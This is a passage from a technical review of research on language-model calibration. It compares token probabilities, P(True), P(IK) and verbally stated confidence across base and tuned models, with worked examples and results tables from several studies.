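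In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) apply the distinction between first-order and second-order accounts of confidence to language models. On a first-order account, stated confidence is a readout of the answer's token probabilities. They favour a second-order account, in which stated confidence comes from a separate evaluation of how well the answer fits the question.

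The lower limit of 0.5 doesn't carry over to language models. A model choosing among many dates may give its top date a probability of only 0.3. A model that samples its replies may also write an answer with a probability of 0.1 even though another had 0.6. A simple readout of the token probabilities could produce low confidence in both cases, so low stated confidence in a wrong answer doesn't show that the model evaluated the answer separately.

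### Available information may go unused

The self-assessment argument shows that a model could report its own estimate, but not that it does. Fleming and Daw describe a human parallel in blindsight, in which people with damage to the visual cortex can distinguish stimuli well above chance but have little idea which of their answers were right. The visual information influences their choices without reaching their confidence reports. In language models, Kumaran and colleagues could decode information about confidence from activations even at points in the text where altering those activations did not change the stated confidence.

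Log loss rewards a model for using its estimate of whether an answer is correct to predict stated confidence only if authors' confidence varies with whether they are right. In the railway example, the authors wrote "certain" after 80% of their dates and were always right, so an estimate of correctness would not help a model predict "certain". Yona, Geva and Matias acknowledge that base models rarely express doubt, because they learn from authoritative text. They also warn that a model trained to hedge could learn a shortcut, such as hedging whenever a question mentions something rare. Its hedges might look like self-assessment as long as its errors were on rare subjects.

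Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, tested whether models' words match their internal uncertainty. They compared two numbers for each claim in an answer. Decisiveness is the probability a reader would give the claim judging only by its wording, which they estimated with another language model. Intrinsic confidence is the share of 20 further answers to the same question that don't contradict the claim. For an answer with *n* claims,

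faithfulness = 1 − (1/*n*) Σ |decisiveness − confidence|

For example, if a model says that the capital is definitely Canberra, its decisiveness is 1. If 8 of the 20 further answers contradict this, its confidence is 0.6, and the answer's faithfulness is also 0.6. To compare models, the researchers averaged the scores so that every level of confidence counted equally. A model that always sounds certain then scores 0.5, because its decisiveness is always 1 and its confidence averages 0.5.

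They tested three Google Gemini models and two OpenAI GPT models on two sets of factual questions. With an ordinary prompt, the models never hedged and scored between 0.52 and 0.57. With prompts that asked them to hedge when uncertain, they scored between 0.51 and 0.70, and their hedges were only weakly related to their confidence. It seems that the information was available but these models' words mostly didn't reflect it. All five were tuned models from 2024 or earlier, so the results don't cover base models and may not hold for newer systems. Yona, Geva and Matias cite later studies in which reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, were better at expressing their confidence.

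Defenders of the explicit-report view reject the test's assumption that a model's confidence in an answer is how consistently it gives that answer.

### Three tasks for a biased coin

Eitan Wagner and Omri Abend set out the explicit-report view in *Express Your Doubts*, which they revised in May 2026. They argue that researchers confuse three tasks, and they illustrate the difference with a biased coin. Suppose (with invented numbers) that the coin lands heads 70% of the time, but that people who write about its tosses write "heads" 80% of the time, perhaps because it is the more familiar example. The best probability for the word "heads" then depends on the task:

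| Task | Aim | Best probability for "heads" |
|---|---|---|
| Estimating the text distribution | Match what people write | 0.8 |
| Predicting a response | Be right as often as possible | 1 |
| Estimating event probabilities | Match how often the coin lands heads | 0.7 |

In pre-training, a model learns to estimate the distribution of text. Training it to answer questions well moves it toward predicting responses. A user who asks how likely a coin is to land heads needs the probability of that event, and neither kind of training directly makes the model's probability for the token "heads" equal to it.

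The text distribution matches the event probabilities if writers saw every outcome and reported it faithfully. But people tend to leave out what seems obvious. Wagner and Abend cite a finding that language models are biased toward describing bananas as green, presumably because writers seldom mention that a banana is yellow.

They recommend asking the model to write the probability itself, such as "70%". They call this second-order prediction, which is unrelated to second-order confidence. Its main advantage is that the probability becomes the answer, so a model that always gives its single best answer will write "70%" every time, which is what the user wanted.

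### Why good guesses have extreme probabilities

Wagner and Abend use an equation to show what happens when a prompt asks someone to predict a toss they haven't seen. The person has beliefs *b* about the coin and some method *f* of turning those beliefs into a guess. In slightly simplified notation, the probability that the next word names outcome *y* is

*P*(*y* | prompt) = Σ *P*(*f* | prompt) × *P*(*f*(*b*) = *y*)

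where the sum runs over all the methods a person might use. Suppose everyone correctly believes that the coin lands heads 70% of the time. Of these people, 80% always name the likelier side, and the other 20% guess at random, naming heads 70% of the time. The probability of "heads" is then 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.94. A base model that learned from their guesses would correctly predict "heads" with probability 0.94, although the chance of heads is 0.7.

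For the token probability to equal the event probability, Wagner and Abend require two conditions:

- Correct belief: the person's estimate matches the real chance.
- Faithful reporting: the person names each outcome as often as they expect it to happen.

The people in the example have correct beliefs, but most of them don't report faithfully in this sense. If they all guessed in proportion to their beliefs but wrongly thought the coin was fair, the probability of "heads" would be 0.5, and the error would come from their beliefs. When either condition fails, the two probabilities can match only by coincidence.

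A person who wants to be right has no reason to report faithfully, because they will be right most often if they always name heads, just as always answering "Canberra" earned the most points. A model that aims at accuracy should therefore put all its probability on its best guess, even if it correctly considers that guess only 70% likely.

In practice, developers usually add a penalty during reward training for moving too far from the starting model, which stops the probability from reaching 1. For example, a model might give "heads" its true chance of 0.7 before reward training, then receive one point each time it names the side the coin lands on. Naming heads earns 0.7 points on average, and naming tails earns 0.3. With the usual penalty (the Kullback–Leibler divergence), the probability of "heads" that maximizes average reward minus the penalty is 0.99 at a penalty weight of 0.1 and 0.78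 at a weight of 1. The model has the same information about the coin in both cases, so the difference in its token probability comes entirely from the penalty weight.

Many studies call tuned models overconfident because the models' answer probabilities exceed their accuracy. Wagner and Abend call this a category error, since "the two distributions were never supposed to coincide". Their argument would also apply to *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts* (2024), which tests models on texts that imply a probability for each possible next word, such as 98/197 for "red" and 99/197 for "blue". A model that treats such a text as a request for its best guess should give "blue" a probability of 1, although the implied probability is barely above one half.

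The argument leaves some token probabilities useful as measures of confidence. A base model may not know what a writer would guess, and it then minimises log loss by spreading its probability over the possible guesses. When the writer knows the answer, as in an exam printed with its key, the model's uncertainty about the next token is also uncertainty about which answer is correct. Wagner and Abend's framework allows for this, since it resembles their case of an observer who faithfully reports an outcome. But their summary of the research on output probabilities as generally finding poor calibration is too sweeping, because it includes Kadavath and colleagues, whose base models were well calibrated on questions with lettered options.

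### The disputed birth date

Wagner and Abend apply their argument to a question from Yona, Aharoni and Geva's paper about when a man named Mark Bils was born. Suppose one model answers with a date, and another gives the same date with an expression of uncertainty. Wagner and Abend argue that the first model need not have a higher probability of producing the date. If the goal is a correct answer and neither model has a better candidate, both should give that date every time.

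For example, a model could give the same date in all 20 samples even though that date has only a 30% chance of being right. Adding "I'm not sure" would then be sensible. On Yona and colleagues' measure, however, the intrinsic confidence is 1, so the hedge counts as unnecessary and lowers the score. Wagner and Abend therefore reject the conclusion that the tested models convey uncertainty poorly. Measuring confidence by agreement between samples solves the problem of paraphrases, but it doesn't answer this objection, because reward training can make the samples agree whether or not they are likely to be right.

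The objection works much better for excessive hedging than for excessive certainty. With ordinary prompts, Yona and colleagues found only the latter, since the models always sounded certain, including about answers they contradicted when asked again. Suppose a model gives one birth date in half of its replies and a different one in the other half, and sounds certain every time. At most one of the dates is right, so at least half of the replies are confidently wrong, whatever the token probabilities mean. (This limit applies to sampled replies. Yona and colleagues scored the answer the model gives when it always picks its most probable token, which could be right more often.)

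Disagreement between samples also helps find errors. Yona, Geva and Matias cite a study in which a score based on how much sampled answers differ in meaning had an average AUROC of 0.79 over 30 combinations of model and task. Wagner and Abend's argument is a good reason not to expect such scores to be calibrated after tuning, but they can still rank answers well.

Yona and colleagues had already noted that predicting the next token and judging factual correctness are different tasks. They concluded that a model's words should match its internal state instead of the facts. Their example is a model that learned from conspiracy forums and is very confident in a false claim. Hedging might make the model better calibrated, but would misrepresent its state. This is a reasonable standard for honesty, but a user deciding whether to rely on the claim needs to know how likely it is to be true, and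 a faithful report of the model's confidence would mislead them.

### The stated number is also predicted text

Asking for a probability avoids the problem with guesses, but a base model predicts the tokens of "70%" the same way it predicts any others. Wagner and Abend write that when the same event can be described in several ways, the output probabilities "reflect manners of expression". Their analysis also applies to stated numbers. In their equation, *y* could be the number a person writes, and *f* the person's way of turning a belief into a number. Some people round to 90%, some exaggerate, and some write "99%" to mean only that they are fairly sure. A base model learns all these habits, along with any mistaken beliefs behind the numbers.

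The explicit-report view is more convincing for probabilities of outside events than for a model's confidence in its own answers. The chance of rain tomorrow doesn't depend on who reports it, so a model that copies a good forecaster's "70%" gives a good number. But the chance that a model's own answer is right depends on the model, and the numbers in its training text describe other people's answers.

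Wagner and Abend don't claim that current models report probabilities well. They attribute the errors to "limitations of the model's reasoning or knowledge, not of the objective", and they expect ordinary post-training to reduce them, but removing the biases from token probabilities would require different training data or a different loss. They also suggest that models could reach better estimates by reasoning, for instance by first building a simple statistical model of the problem. They accept that a model can't list a probability for every possible long output, such as a story.

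Their reply is right that the user wants an accurate stated probability, but a base model is trained to predict what authors write. In the railway example, better reasoning would not lower the best prediction for "certain" after an author's date, because the authors would still write "certain" 80% of the time. The reply therefore depends on further training that rewards accurate numbers. If that training concerns the model's confidence in its own answers, it has to take account of whether those answers are right.

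The explicit-report view also applies to P(True), because P(True) is itself a token probability. A tuned model that maximizes the accuracy of its verdicts should always choose "True" for an answer to which it assigns a 70% chance of being right. Its P(True) would then be close to 1 instead of 0.7. Wagner and Abend make an exception for estimators that developers train specifically to produce probabilities. This exception would cover the true-or-false predictor that Lin and colleagues trained on GPT-3's own answers.

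### Questions that divide the three views

Part of the disagreement is about which quantity deserves the name "confidence", and experiments can't settle that. They can help with these questions:

- What do base models show? On the imitation view, a base model's stated confidence should depend on who seems to be writing, even when its answer probabilities are accurate. On the self-assessment view, it should also be higher for the model's right answers than for its wrong ones among questions that people find equally hard. Wagner and Abend's framework doesn't predict that a base model will state good numbers.
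- Why do tuned models differ from base models? The imitation view points to the new example replies and to rewards for sounding sure. Yona, Geva and Matias think that tuning degrades a good internal signal. For Wagner and Abend, tuning changes the task, so answer probabilities become extreme even if the model's knowledge stays the same.
- What does the model compute the stated number from? It could use cues that predict an author's wording, such as the topic and style of the text. It could also read out the answer's token probabilities, or evaluate the answer separately. The explicit-report view is compatible with any of these, provided the number matches the events.
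- Does training fix the problem? If a model already has a good estimate and only needs to learn to put it into words, a little training should help a lot and carry over to new subjects. On the imitation view, more examples of human confidence would only give the model new habits to copy, so training has to compare the stated number with the model's own results. Wagner and Abend see no fundamental obstacle. Yona, Geva and Matias point out a practical one, which is that fixed examples go out of date as a model learns. An example reply of "I don't know" teaches false doubt to a model that does know the answer.

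## Base models: token probabilities against stated confidence

Base models give the most direct test of the three views, because they are trained only to minimize log loss. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues measured four kinds of confidence in the base versions of six openly available models, two each from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families. Their questions came from MMLU, a collection of four-option multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects.

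### Four scores for the same options

The answer probabilities are those the model assigns to the four option letters. For the other three scores, the researchers filled in each option in turn as the answer, right or wrong. They then computed P(True) for that answer, or asked the model to state its confidence in it, either as a percentage from 0% to 100% or as one of seven phrases.

The table gives the ECE for each score, with the Brier score in brackets. Lower is better for both. The "B" in a model's name stands for billions of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

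| Base model | Questions right | Letters | P(True) | Stated percentage | Stated phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63% | 0.066 (0.171) | 0.191 (0.193) | 0.348 (0.317) | 0.316 (0.287) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74% | 0.057 (0.123) | 0.027 (0.099) | 0.173 (0.141) | 0.275 (0.198) |
| Qwen3 4B | 68% | 0.043 (0.171) | 0.164 (0.173) | 0.454 (0.418) | 0.412 (0.360) |
| Qwen3 30B | 81% | 0.040 (0.114) | 0.133 (0.142) | 0.404 (0.338) | 0.359 (0.281) |
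| Gemma 3 4B | 49% | 0.062 (0.197) | 0.021 (0.188) | 0.456 (0.393) | 0.345 (0.306) |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73% | 0.103 (0.142) | 0.043 (0.180) | 0.521 (0.447) | 0.336 (0.294) |

For Llama 3.1 8B, the letter probabilities differ from the actual frequencies by 0.066 on average, and the stated percentages by 0.348, about five times as much. In all six models, both kinds of stated confidence have a higher ECE and Brier score than both kinds of token probability.

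A program that gives every option a confidence of 25%, without using the questions, has an ECE of 0, because exactly a quarter of the options are right, and a Brier score of 0.1875. Brier scores are worse than this baseline for the stated percentages of five of the six models and for the stated phrases of all six.

Gemma 3 4B's P(True) has the lowest ECE in the table, 0.021, but its Brier score of 0.188 is no better than the program's. Its P(True) must be close to 25% for most options, right or wrong. Llama 3.1 70B's P(True) is a much better result, with an ECE of 0.027 and a Brier score of 0.099, both lower than for the same model's letter probabilities.

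All six accuracies in the table are whole multiples of 1/285, which suggests a sample of 285 questions, so small differences may be noise. Most of the gaps between stated confidence and the answer-letter probabilities are far too large for noise to explain.

### How fair the comparison is

The probabilities of the answer letters have a calibration advantage that doesn't depend on what the model knows. They sum to at most 1, so they average at most 0.25 across the four options, and a quarter of the options are correct. A model can still put too much probability on one letter, but it can't be overconfident on average across the four.

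This limits how bad the ECE can look. Suppose a model puts all its probability on one letter every time and is right on a fraction *A* of the questions. A quarter of the options then have a confidence of 1, with a gap of 1 − *A*. The other three quarters have a confidence of 0, but (1 − *A*)/3 of them are right. The ECE is

¼(1 − *A*) + ¾ · (1 − *A*)/3 = (1 − *A*)/2

At Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy, this limit is 0.186, so even complete certainty about every answer would give a lower ECE than that of the model's stated percentages. For Gemma 3 27B the limit is 0.135, and the ECE of its letter probabilities is not far below that, at 0.103. Stated confidence has no such limit, and its ECE can reach 0.75 if the model says it is certain of every option.

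Asking about three wrong options for every right one also makes stated confidence look worse than it might in ordinary use. The ECE can't be smaller than the difference between average confidence and average accuracy, so Llama 3.1 8B's stated confidence averages at most 0.25 + 0.348, or about 60%. An average of 60% would be far too high across all the options, a quarter of which are right, but close to accurate for the options the model would choose itself, 63% of which are right. Its high ECE may come mainly from not lowering its stated confidence for options it would reject. Someone who asks a model about its own answer would see less of this problem.

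Neither objection explains why P(True) is so much better calibrated than stated confidence. P(True) also rates every option separately, without requiring the ratings to add up to a fixed total, and covers the same three wrong options per question. Its ECE could therefore be just as high, but it averages 0.096 over the six models, compared with 0.393 for percentages and 0.340 for phrases.

Another possible explanation is that base models can't reliably follow a request for a confidence level. Kim and Kang asked each of five base models for a guess and a probability on 3,972 questions. They could use 97% of the replies from Qwen3.5-9B but only 16% of those from Llama-3-8B and 12% of those from Ministral-3-8B, because the models often didn't follow the requested format. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues avoided missing answers by comparing the probabilities of a fixed list of replies, from "0%" to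 "100%". This always produces a number, even when the model would most likely have written something else.

An unfamiliar format could hurt P(True) too, but probably less, because true-or-false quizzes are common, whereas few documents follow an exam answer with a question about confidence and a percentage. A format problem doesn't clearly count against the imitation view, which would itself explain poor stated numbers partly by the kinds of text authors write. But with such a problem, the test may measure how well a model handles an unfamiliar prompt as much as how authors express confidence.

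The researchers also read the two scores differently. P(True) is the probability the model assigns to the word "true", whereas a stated percentage is only the model's most likely reply. Suppose a model gives "90%" a probability of 0.4, and "50%" and "10%" probabilities of 0.3 each. Its stated confidence is 90%, but the average of the three percentages, weighted by their probabilities, is 54%.

Reading P(True) in the same way could make its calibration much worse. If a model's P(True) is below 0.5 for every option, its top reply is always "false". Counting that as a confidence of 0 gives an ECE of 0.25, however accurate the underlying probabilities are. A fairer test of the model's probabilities would use the weighted average of all 101 percentages. But the single number is the right thing to score for someone reading the model's reply, because it is all they see.

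Even the top reply isn't quite what the model would be most likely to write. Longer replies tend to have lower probabilities, so Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared each reply's probability with its probability in a neutral prompt that omits the question. Suppose "90%" has a probability of 0.30 with or without the question, while "35%" rises from 0.01 without the question to 0.02 with it. The correction favours "35%" because its probability doubled. It therefore removes some of the model's general preference for popular numbers, a habit that the imitation view expects a base model to learn.

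Answer probabilities also depend on the prompt. Kim and Kang kept each base model's answer and stated confidence fixed, and measured the answer's token probability both after a bare question and after the prompt that asked for a confidence level. Switching prompts changed the difference in ECE between token probability and stated confidence by 0.140 on average. The change was about twice as large in the tuned versions, but even base models have no single answer probability to compare with the stated number.

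### Earlier tests of letters, P(True) and P(IK)

The good results for letters agree with older work. In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues tested base models with 0.8 to 52 billion parameters on several sets of multiple-choice questions. The largest models were well calibrated, even on logic questions that were difficult for them and on questions about common misconceptions. Calibration generally improved with model size and with a few solved examples in the prompt.

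Replacing the last option with "none of the above" sharply reduced both accuracy and calibration, and as many as 20 solved examples in the prompt didn't fix the problem. To choose among concrete options, a model only has to judge which is most plausible, while "none of the above" requires it to judge whether any of them is good enough. Calibrated probabilities on option letters are therefore weak evidence that a model can assess an answer in isolation.

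P(True) tests this ability more directly. Kadavath and colleagues took the correct option and one random wrong option from each question and asked the models whether each was true. Their largest model was well calibrated except at the extremes, where it was overconfident. Judging their own answers to trivia, arithmetic, programming and other problems was harder for the models. Without examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50%. With 20 examples, it was reasonably calibrated, and the answers that the largest model rated above 50% were much more likely to be right than its answers overall.

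A model has difficulty judging its own answers partly because its mistakes are answers it already found plausible. Answers from smaller models were easier to classify as right or wrong, whichever model did the judging. Kadavath and colleagues note that language models typically have no explicit way to tell their own words from someone else's, which may also make the task harder. Showing a model five of its own answers to the same question before asking it to judge one of them helped, mainly on questions with short answers. The model could then use, for example, any disagreement among those answers.

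Kadavath and colleagues also studied P(IK), where IK stands for "I know". This is the probability that a model will answer a question correctly, estimated before it has proposed any answer. Base models don't produce this score on their own, so the researchers added a small extra output to the network and trained the whole model to predict its own success. They sampled 30 answers to each trivia question and used the fraction that were correct as the training target.

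On new trivia questions, P(IK) was well calibrated and had an AUROC of 0.864. On other tasks it was often badly calibrated, and how well it ranked questions varied. After training on trivia alone, its AUROC was 0.928 for arithmetic but only 0.606 for predicting the last word of a passage. Adding the last-word task and two others to the training raised the last-word AUROC to 0.853.

An accurate P(IK) score might reflect only how hard a question is for any model. To check this, the researchers compared two models of similar ability that had learned from different text. Each was somewhat better at predicting its own success than the other's, so the score partly measured something specific to the model.

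They also trained a model to express P(IK) in words by answering the question "With what confidence could you answer this question?" with 0%, 10% and so on up to 100%. They had hoped that examples in the prompt would help this version a great deal on new tasks, but they dropped it after early experiments showed no major gains. They trained both versions on the model's own results, so the P(IK) work shows that a network can learn to estimate its own success. It doesn't show that training with log loss on ordinary text makes a model state that estimate.

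The best-known comparison of calibration before and after tuning is in OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4, where the base model's answer probabilities are well calibrated and the tuned model's are worse. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that tuning also worsened the calibration of answer-letter probabilities in all six of their models. But in *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification*, Ganesh, Dozier and Seals (2026) found that tuning had inconsistent effects on calibration when models with up to 9 billion parameters sorted requests to a voice assistant by purpose.

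### When agreement between samples is calibrated

Most questions people ask don't come with lettered options. Nakkiran and colleagues tested base models on open questions. They sampled 50 replies to each question, grouped those with the same meaning, and took the largest group's share of the replies as the model's confidence.

They ran more than 650 tests on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using two sets of factual questions and two sets of mathematics problems. Each prompt contained five examples with answers written as a short phrase, a full sentence or step-by-step reasoning, and the models answered in the same style. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered with a phrase or a sentence. Which of the two they used made little difference, as expected if calibration concerns the meaning of an answer and not its wording. Unlike Kadavath and colleagues, they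 found no improvement with size, and even models with under a billion parameters did well.

Nakkiran and colleagues conjectured that this works when a model can estimate in advance how its answers will divide among the possible meanings. To test this, they trained a small add-on to a base model to predict the division from the question alone. The add-on only had to predict what the model would say, right or wrong, so the test needed no correct answers. Across Qwen2.5 models of several sizes and all three answer styles, models whose answers to school mathematics problems were easier to predict were also better calibrated.

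Step-by-step reasoning makes the prediction harder, because the model usually has to work through the problem before it can determine its final answer. On mathematics problems, base models that were calibrated when they answered immediately became underconfident when they reasoned first. On the school problems, the most common answer was almost always right, but often only a modest share of the solutions reached it. For example, if 30 of 50 solutions reach the right answer and the rest contain various errors, the confidence is 0.6, even though the most common answer is right nearly every time on such problems.

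A comparison within one family of models suggests that the training loss matters more for calibration than the assistant format does. Nakkiran and colleagues tested a Mistral base model, a second version trained further on example replies with log loss, and a third made by training the second on pairs of better and worse replies. The first two were fairly well calibrated. The third, whose last stage of training didn't use a proper loss, was significantly miscalibrated.

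Their theory also requires questions that resemble the training text. They would not expect calibrated agreement on questions about common misconceptions, where many authors give the same wrong answer. Kadavath and colleagues found good calibration on such questions, but they showed the models lettered options. Calibration may have been good because the options make the text look like an exam, and the letter printed after an exam question is usually right even when popular belief is wrong.

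Nakkiran and colleagues exclude stated confidence from their paper, but their theorem applies to any way of sorting replies, including by the confidence phrase in each reply. Calibration for phrases would only mean that the model uses each phrase as often as authors do. In the railway example, if the model answered a question about one station 50 times, about 15 replies would give its top date, so its calibrated confidence in that date would be 0.3. But about 40 of the 50 replies would say "certain".

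### What the three views make of these results

If the imitation view is right, P(True) should do better than stated confidence wherever the training text labels answers as true or false. MMLU is a favourable case because people wrote its wrong options to look plausible, as they do in quizzes and marked tests. P(True) had a lower ECE and Brier score than stated confidence in all six models.

The same result would follow if a base model had an internal estimate of whether an answer is right and could express it more easily as "True" than as a percentage. The result could also come partly from the measurement, because P(True) was read as a full probability and the percentage as a single reply. Because people wrote all the options, the result doesn't show how well P(True) would detect the models' own mistakes. A stronger test of the prediction would be to train two models on the same text, with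 the labels on answers removed for one of them, and see whether that model's P(True) got worse.

On the self-assessment view, P(True) and P(IK) show that base models contain information about correctness. Llama 3.1 70B's stated percentages, which had a Brier score of 0.141, support the view more directly. Every MMLU question, however hard, has one right option and three wrong ones, so percentages that depended only on difficulty could not score below 0.1875. Llama's percentages must therefore differ between options of the same question and tend to be higher for the right one.

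This means question difficulty can't fully explain that model's stated confidence. The model could still be imitating, since it can use an estimate of correctness to predict what an author would say. The other five models' stated percentages had Brier scores between 0.317 and 0.447. These percentages may still rank right options above wrong ones, because poor calibration can worsen a Brier score even when the ranking is good. The researchers didn't report AUROC, which measures ranking.

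Wagner and Abend's explicit-report view is compatible with both the good token probabilities and the poor stated numbers. On exam questions, estimating the text is nearly the same task as estimating the truth, and the view doesn't predict that a base model will state good numbers. But these results suggest that someone with only a base model can better judge how far to trust its answer to a short question by reading P(True) after a few examples, or by sampling the answer many times, than by asking for a number.

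## Tuned models: why studies disagree about which score is better

In 2023, Tian and colleagues reported that in most of their tests on tuned models, the confidence a model stated was better calibrated than its answer probability, the opposite of the pattern in base models. This seems to contradict the argument that stated confidence imitates authors. Later studies have reached conflicting results, largely because they differ in which answers they scored and how they scored them.

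### The 2023 result

Tian and colleagues tested ChatGPT (gpt-3.5-turbo), GPT-4, Claude 1, Claude 2 and Llama-2-70B-Chat. They used 1,000 trivia questions from TriviaQA, 1,000 science exam questions from SciQ, and the 817 questions in TruthfulQA, which test whether models repeat common misconceptions. The models answered in their own words, and GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 judged whether each answer matched the reference answer.

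Each cell below gives three ECEs. The first is for the answer probability, estimated from ten samples. The second is for the number the model stated with a single guess. The third is for the guess the model gave the highest probability when asked for four guesses with a probability for each.

| Model | TriviaQA | SciQ | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0.140 / 0.068 / 0.054 | 0.256 / 0.234 / 0.065 | 0.451 / 0.389 / 0.203 |
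| GPT-4 | 0.078 / 0.024 / 0.041 | 0.219 / 0.201 / 0.056 | 0.445 / 0.350 / 0.198 |
| Claude 1 | 0.074 / 0.049 / 0.075 | 0.216 / 0.265 / 0.151 | 0.432 / 0.440 / 0.372 |
| Claude 2 | 0.089 / 0.072 / 0.072 | 0.181 / 0.204 / 0.048 | 0.409 / 0.345 / 0.274 |
| Llama-2-70B-Chat | 0.151 / 0.071 / 0.069 | 0.266 / 0.196 / 0.105 | 0.405 / 0.386 / 0.231 |

With a single guess, stated confidence had the lower ECE in 12 of the 15 cells, but it halved the error in only three, all on TriviaQA. With four guesses it had the lower ECE in 14 cells and more than halved the error in eight. Much of the improvement therefore came from making the model list alternatives. Tian and colleagues took the idea from psychology studies in which people became less overconfident after considering other answers. Listing alternatives may also help simply because the probabilities of four different guesses should not add up to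 more than 1, which leaves less for the best one.

The timing of the request also mattered. When the researchers asked ChatGPT for its confidence in a second message, after it had given a single guess, the ECE on SciQ was 0.340, worse than the 0.234 when it gave its guess and confidence in one reply and the 0.256 for the answer probability. Having the model explain its reasoning first did not help.

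The researchers estimated the answer probability from ten samples, which put that score at some disadvantage. An answer with a true probability of 0.95 appears in all ten samples about 60% of the time, which gives it a confidence of exactly 1. Temperature scaling, as they define it, can't lower a confidence of 1. However, they also tried 20 samples with ChatGPT and found no meaningful improvement. For the Claude models, they kept the default sampling setting, which limits sampling to the most likely tokens, up to a total probability of 0.7. If one token has a probability of 0.7 or more, the model always picks it, so a one-token answer with a probability of 0.7 would also get a confidence of 1.

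Stated confidence did less well at separating right answers from wrong ones. Tian and colleagues measured how accurate a model's answers are when a user keeps only the most confident ones, averaged over every possible cutoff. With a single guess, stated confidence beat the answer probability in eight of the 15 cells, but in none of the three for Claude 1. Llama-2-70B-Chat's stated confidence did worse on this measure on both TriviaQA and SciQ, so Tian and colleagues call their results for that model mixed. A method also scores higher on this measure when its answers are more accurate, and the two methods could pick different answers to the same question, so the measure doesn't isolate the quality of the confidence scores.

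### What tuning does to the two scores

A model's stated confidence can be better calibrated than its answer probability either because the stated confidence is well calibrated or because tuning has made the answer probability worse. Training a model to earn reward pushes its probability toward a single answer, even if the model is uncertain. Tian and colleagues compared Llama-2-70B before and after tuning and found that tuning generally made its answer probabilities less calibrated.

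In a later study, *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe (2026) measured both changes together, comparing the base and tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on three sets of multiple-choice questions. They took the option with the highest probability as the model's answer, then asked the model for the probability that this answer was right, so both scores rated the same answer.

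Tuning made the answer probabilities more extreme without making the models much more accurate. Proskurina and colleagues measured how evenly a model spread its probability over the options, on a scale from 0 (all on one option) to 1 (equal shares). For Qwen on MMLU, the spread fell from 0.430 to 0.131 while accuracy stayed at about 72%.

The ECE of the answer probability rose in all nine combinations of model and question set, and the ECE of stated confidence fell in six. Averaged over the nine:

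| | Base | Tuned |
|---|---|---|
| ECE of answer probability | 0.049 | 0.132 |
| ECE of stated confidence | 0.312 | 0.247 |
| Difference | 0.264 | 0.115 |

The difference shrank by about 0.15, more than half of it because the answer probability got worse. Even after tuning, stated confidence never had a lower ECE than the answer probability. The closest result was a tie at 0.085, for Llama on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions.

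The improvement in stated confidence doesn't show that the models became better at judging their answers. The base version of Llama stated an average confidence of about 48% on each question set, which was far too low for ARC-Easy, where 82% of its answers were right. The tuned version averaged about 91% on each set, which cut the ECE on ARC-Easy from 0.330 to 0.085. On MMLU, only 68% of the tuned model's answers were right, so 91% was too high and the ECE rose from 0.166 to 0.237. A model that wrote "91%" after every answer would show much the same pattern.

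### Rewards for sounding sure

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, investigated the reward used in training as a possible cause of high stated confidence. Developers often compute this reward with a reward model, a second model trained on people's choices between pairs of replies to score a reply's quality. If the reward model gives higher scores to confident replies, training will make the language model sound more confident.

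To test this, Leng and colleagues took about 3,000 pairs of replies from a public dataset in which one reply of each pair is marked as better. They added a line to each reply with a random confidence score, either high (7 to 10) or low (0 to 3). A reward model called ArmoRM then scored the replies:

| Comparison | Preferred by ArmoRM |
|---|---|
| The better reply, with a high or a low score | High 2,884 times, low 89 times |
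| The worse reply, with a high or a low score | High 2,598 times, low 374 times |
| The better reply with a low score, or the worse reply with a high score | Better 1,198 times, worse 1,754 times |
| The better reply or the worse reply, with no scores | Better 2,737 times, worse 231 times |

The preference in the first row is reasonable, since a good reply deserves a high confidence score. But ArmoRM also preferred high confidence on bad replies, by almost seven to one. Adding the misleading scores raised the share of pairs in which it preferred the worse reply from 8% to 59%. Tulu 2, which was trained directly on pairs of replies and can also serve as a reward model, had a weaker bias. It preferred the high score on worse replies 1,755 times and the low score 1,222 times.

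This bias had a less consistent effect on the language models trained with such rewards. Leng and colleagues say that ordinary reward training made calibration worse, but their detailed results are mixed. They ran 12 tests of stated confidence on each of two models, using six question sets and two kinds of prompt. The ECE fell in nine of the tests for Llama3-8B and rose in eight for Mistral-7B, mostly by very little. This training included no requests for a confidence score, so the reward model's bias toward high confidence scores could not directly affect it.

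They also trained the models on a version of the prompts in which a quarter of the single-question ones asked for a score. Llama3-8B's ECE was higher than after ordinary reward training in nine of the 12 tests. On SciQ, its AUROC when answering directly fell from 0.65 to 0.50, so its stated confidence no longer separated right answers from wrong ones. Mistral-7B's ECE was higher in only half of the tests.

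The best evidence that the reward can change a language model's stated confidence comes from Leng and colleagues. They retrained the reward model to reward high confidence on better replies and low confidence on worse ones, then trained the language models on the same prompts as before. The ECE of stated confidence was lower in all 24 tests. Training with an ordinary reward model differs from imitation, but neither compares the stated confidence with how often the model is right.

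### Why the share of right answers matters

The tuned models in Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues' study seem to tell a different story from those that Tian and colleagues tested. These are the ECEs when the researchers used the chat format that each developer supplies:

| Tuned model | Questions right | Letters | P(True) | Stated percentage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69% | 0.167 | 0.233 | 0.513 |
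| Llama 3.1 70B | 79% | 0.109 | 0.113 | 0.414 |
| Qwen3 4B | 73% | 0.242 | 0.214 | 0.654 |
| Qwen3 30B | 83% | 0.137 | 0.194 | 0.676 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 58% | 0.421 | 0.655 | 0.713 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 74% | 0.245 | 0.318 | 0.677 |

Every score in the table is worse than the base version's, and stated percentages still score worst in every model. Tuning raised the ECE of the letter probabilities by 0.131 on average, and the chat format added only another 0.027.

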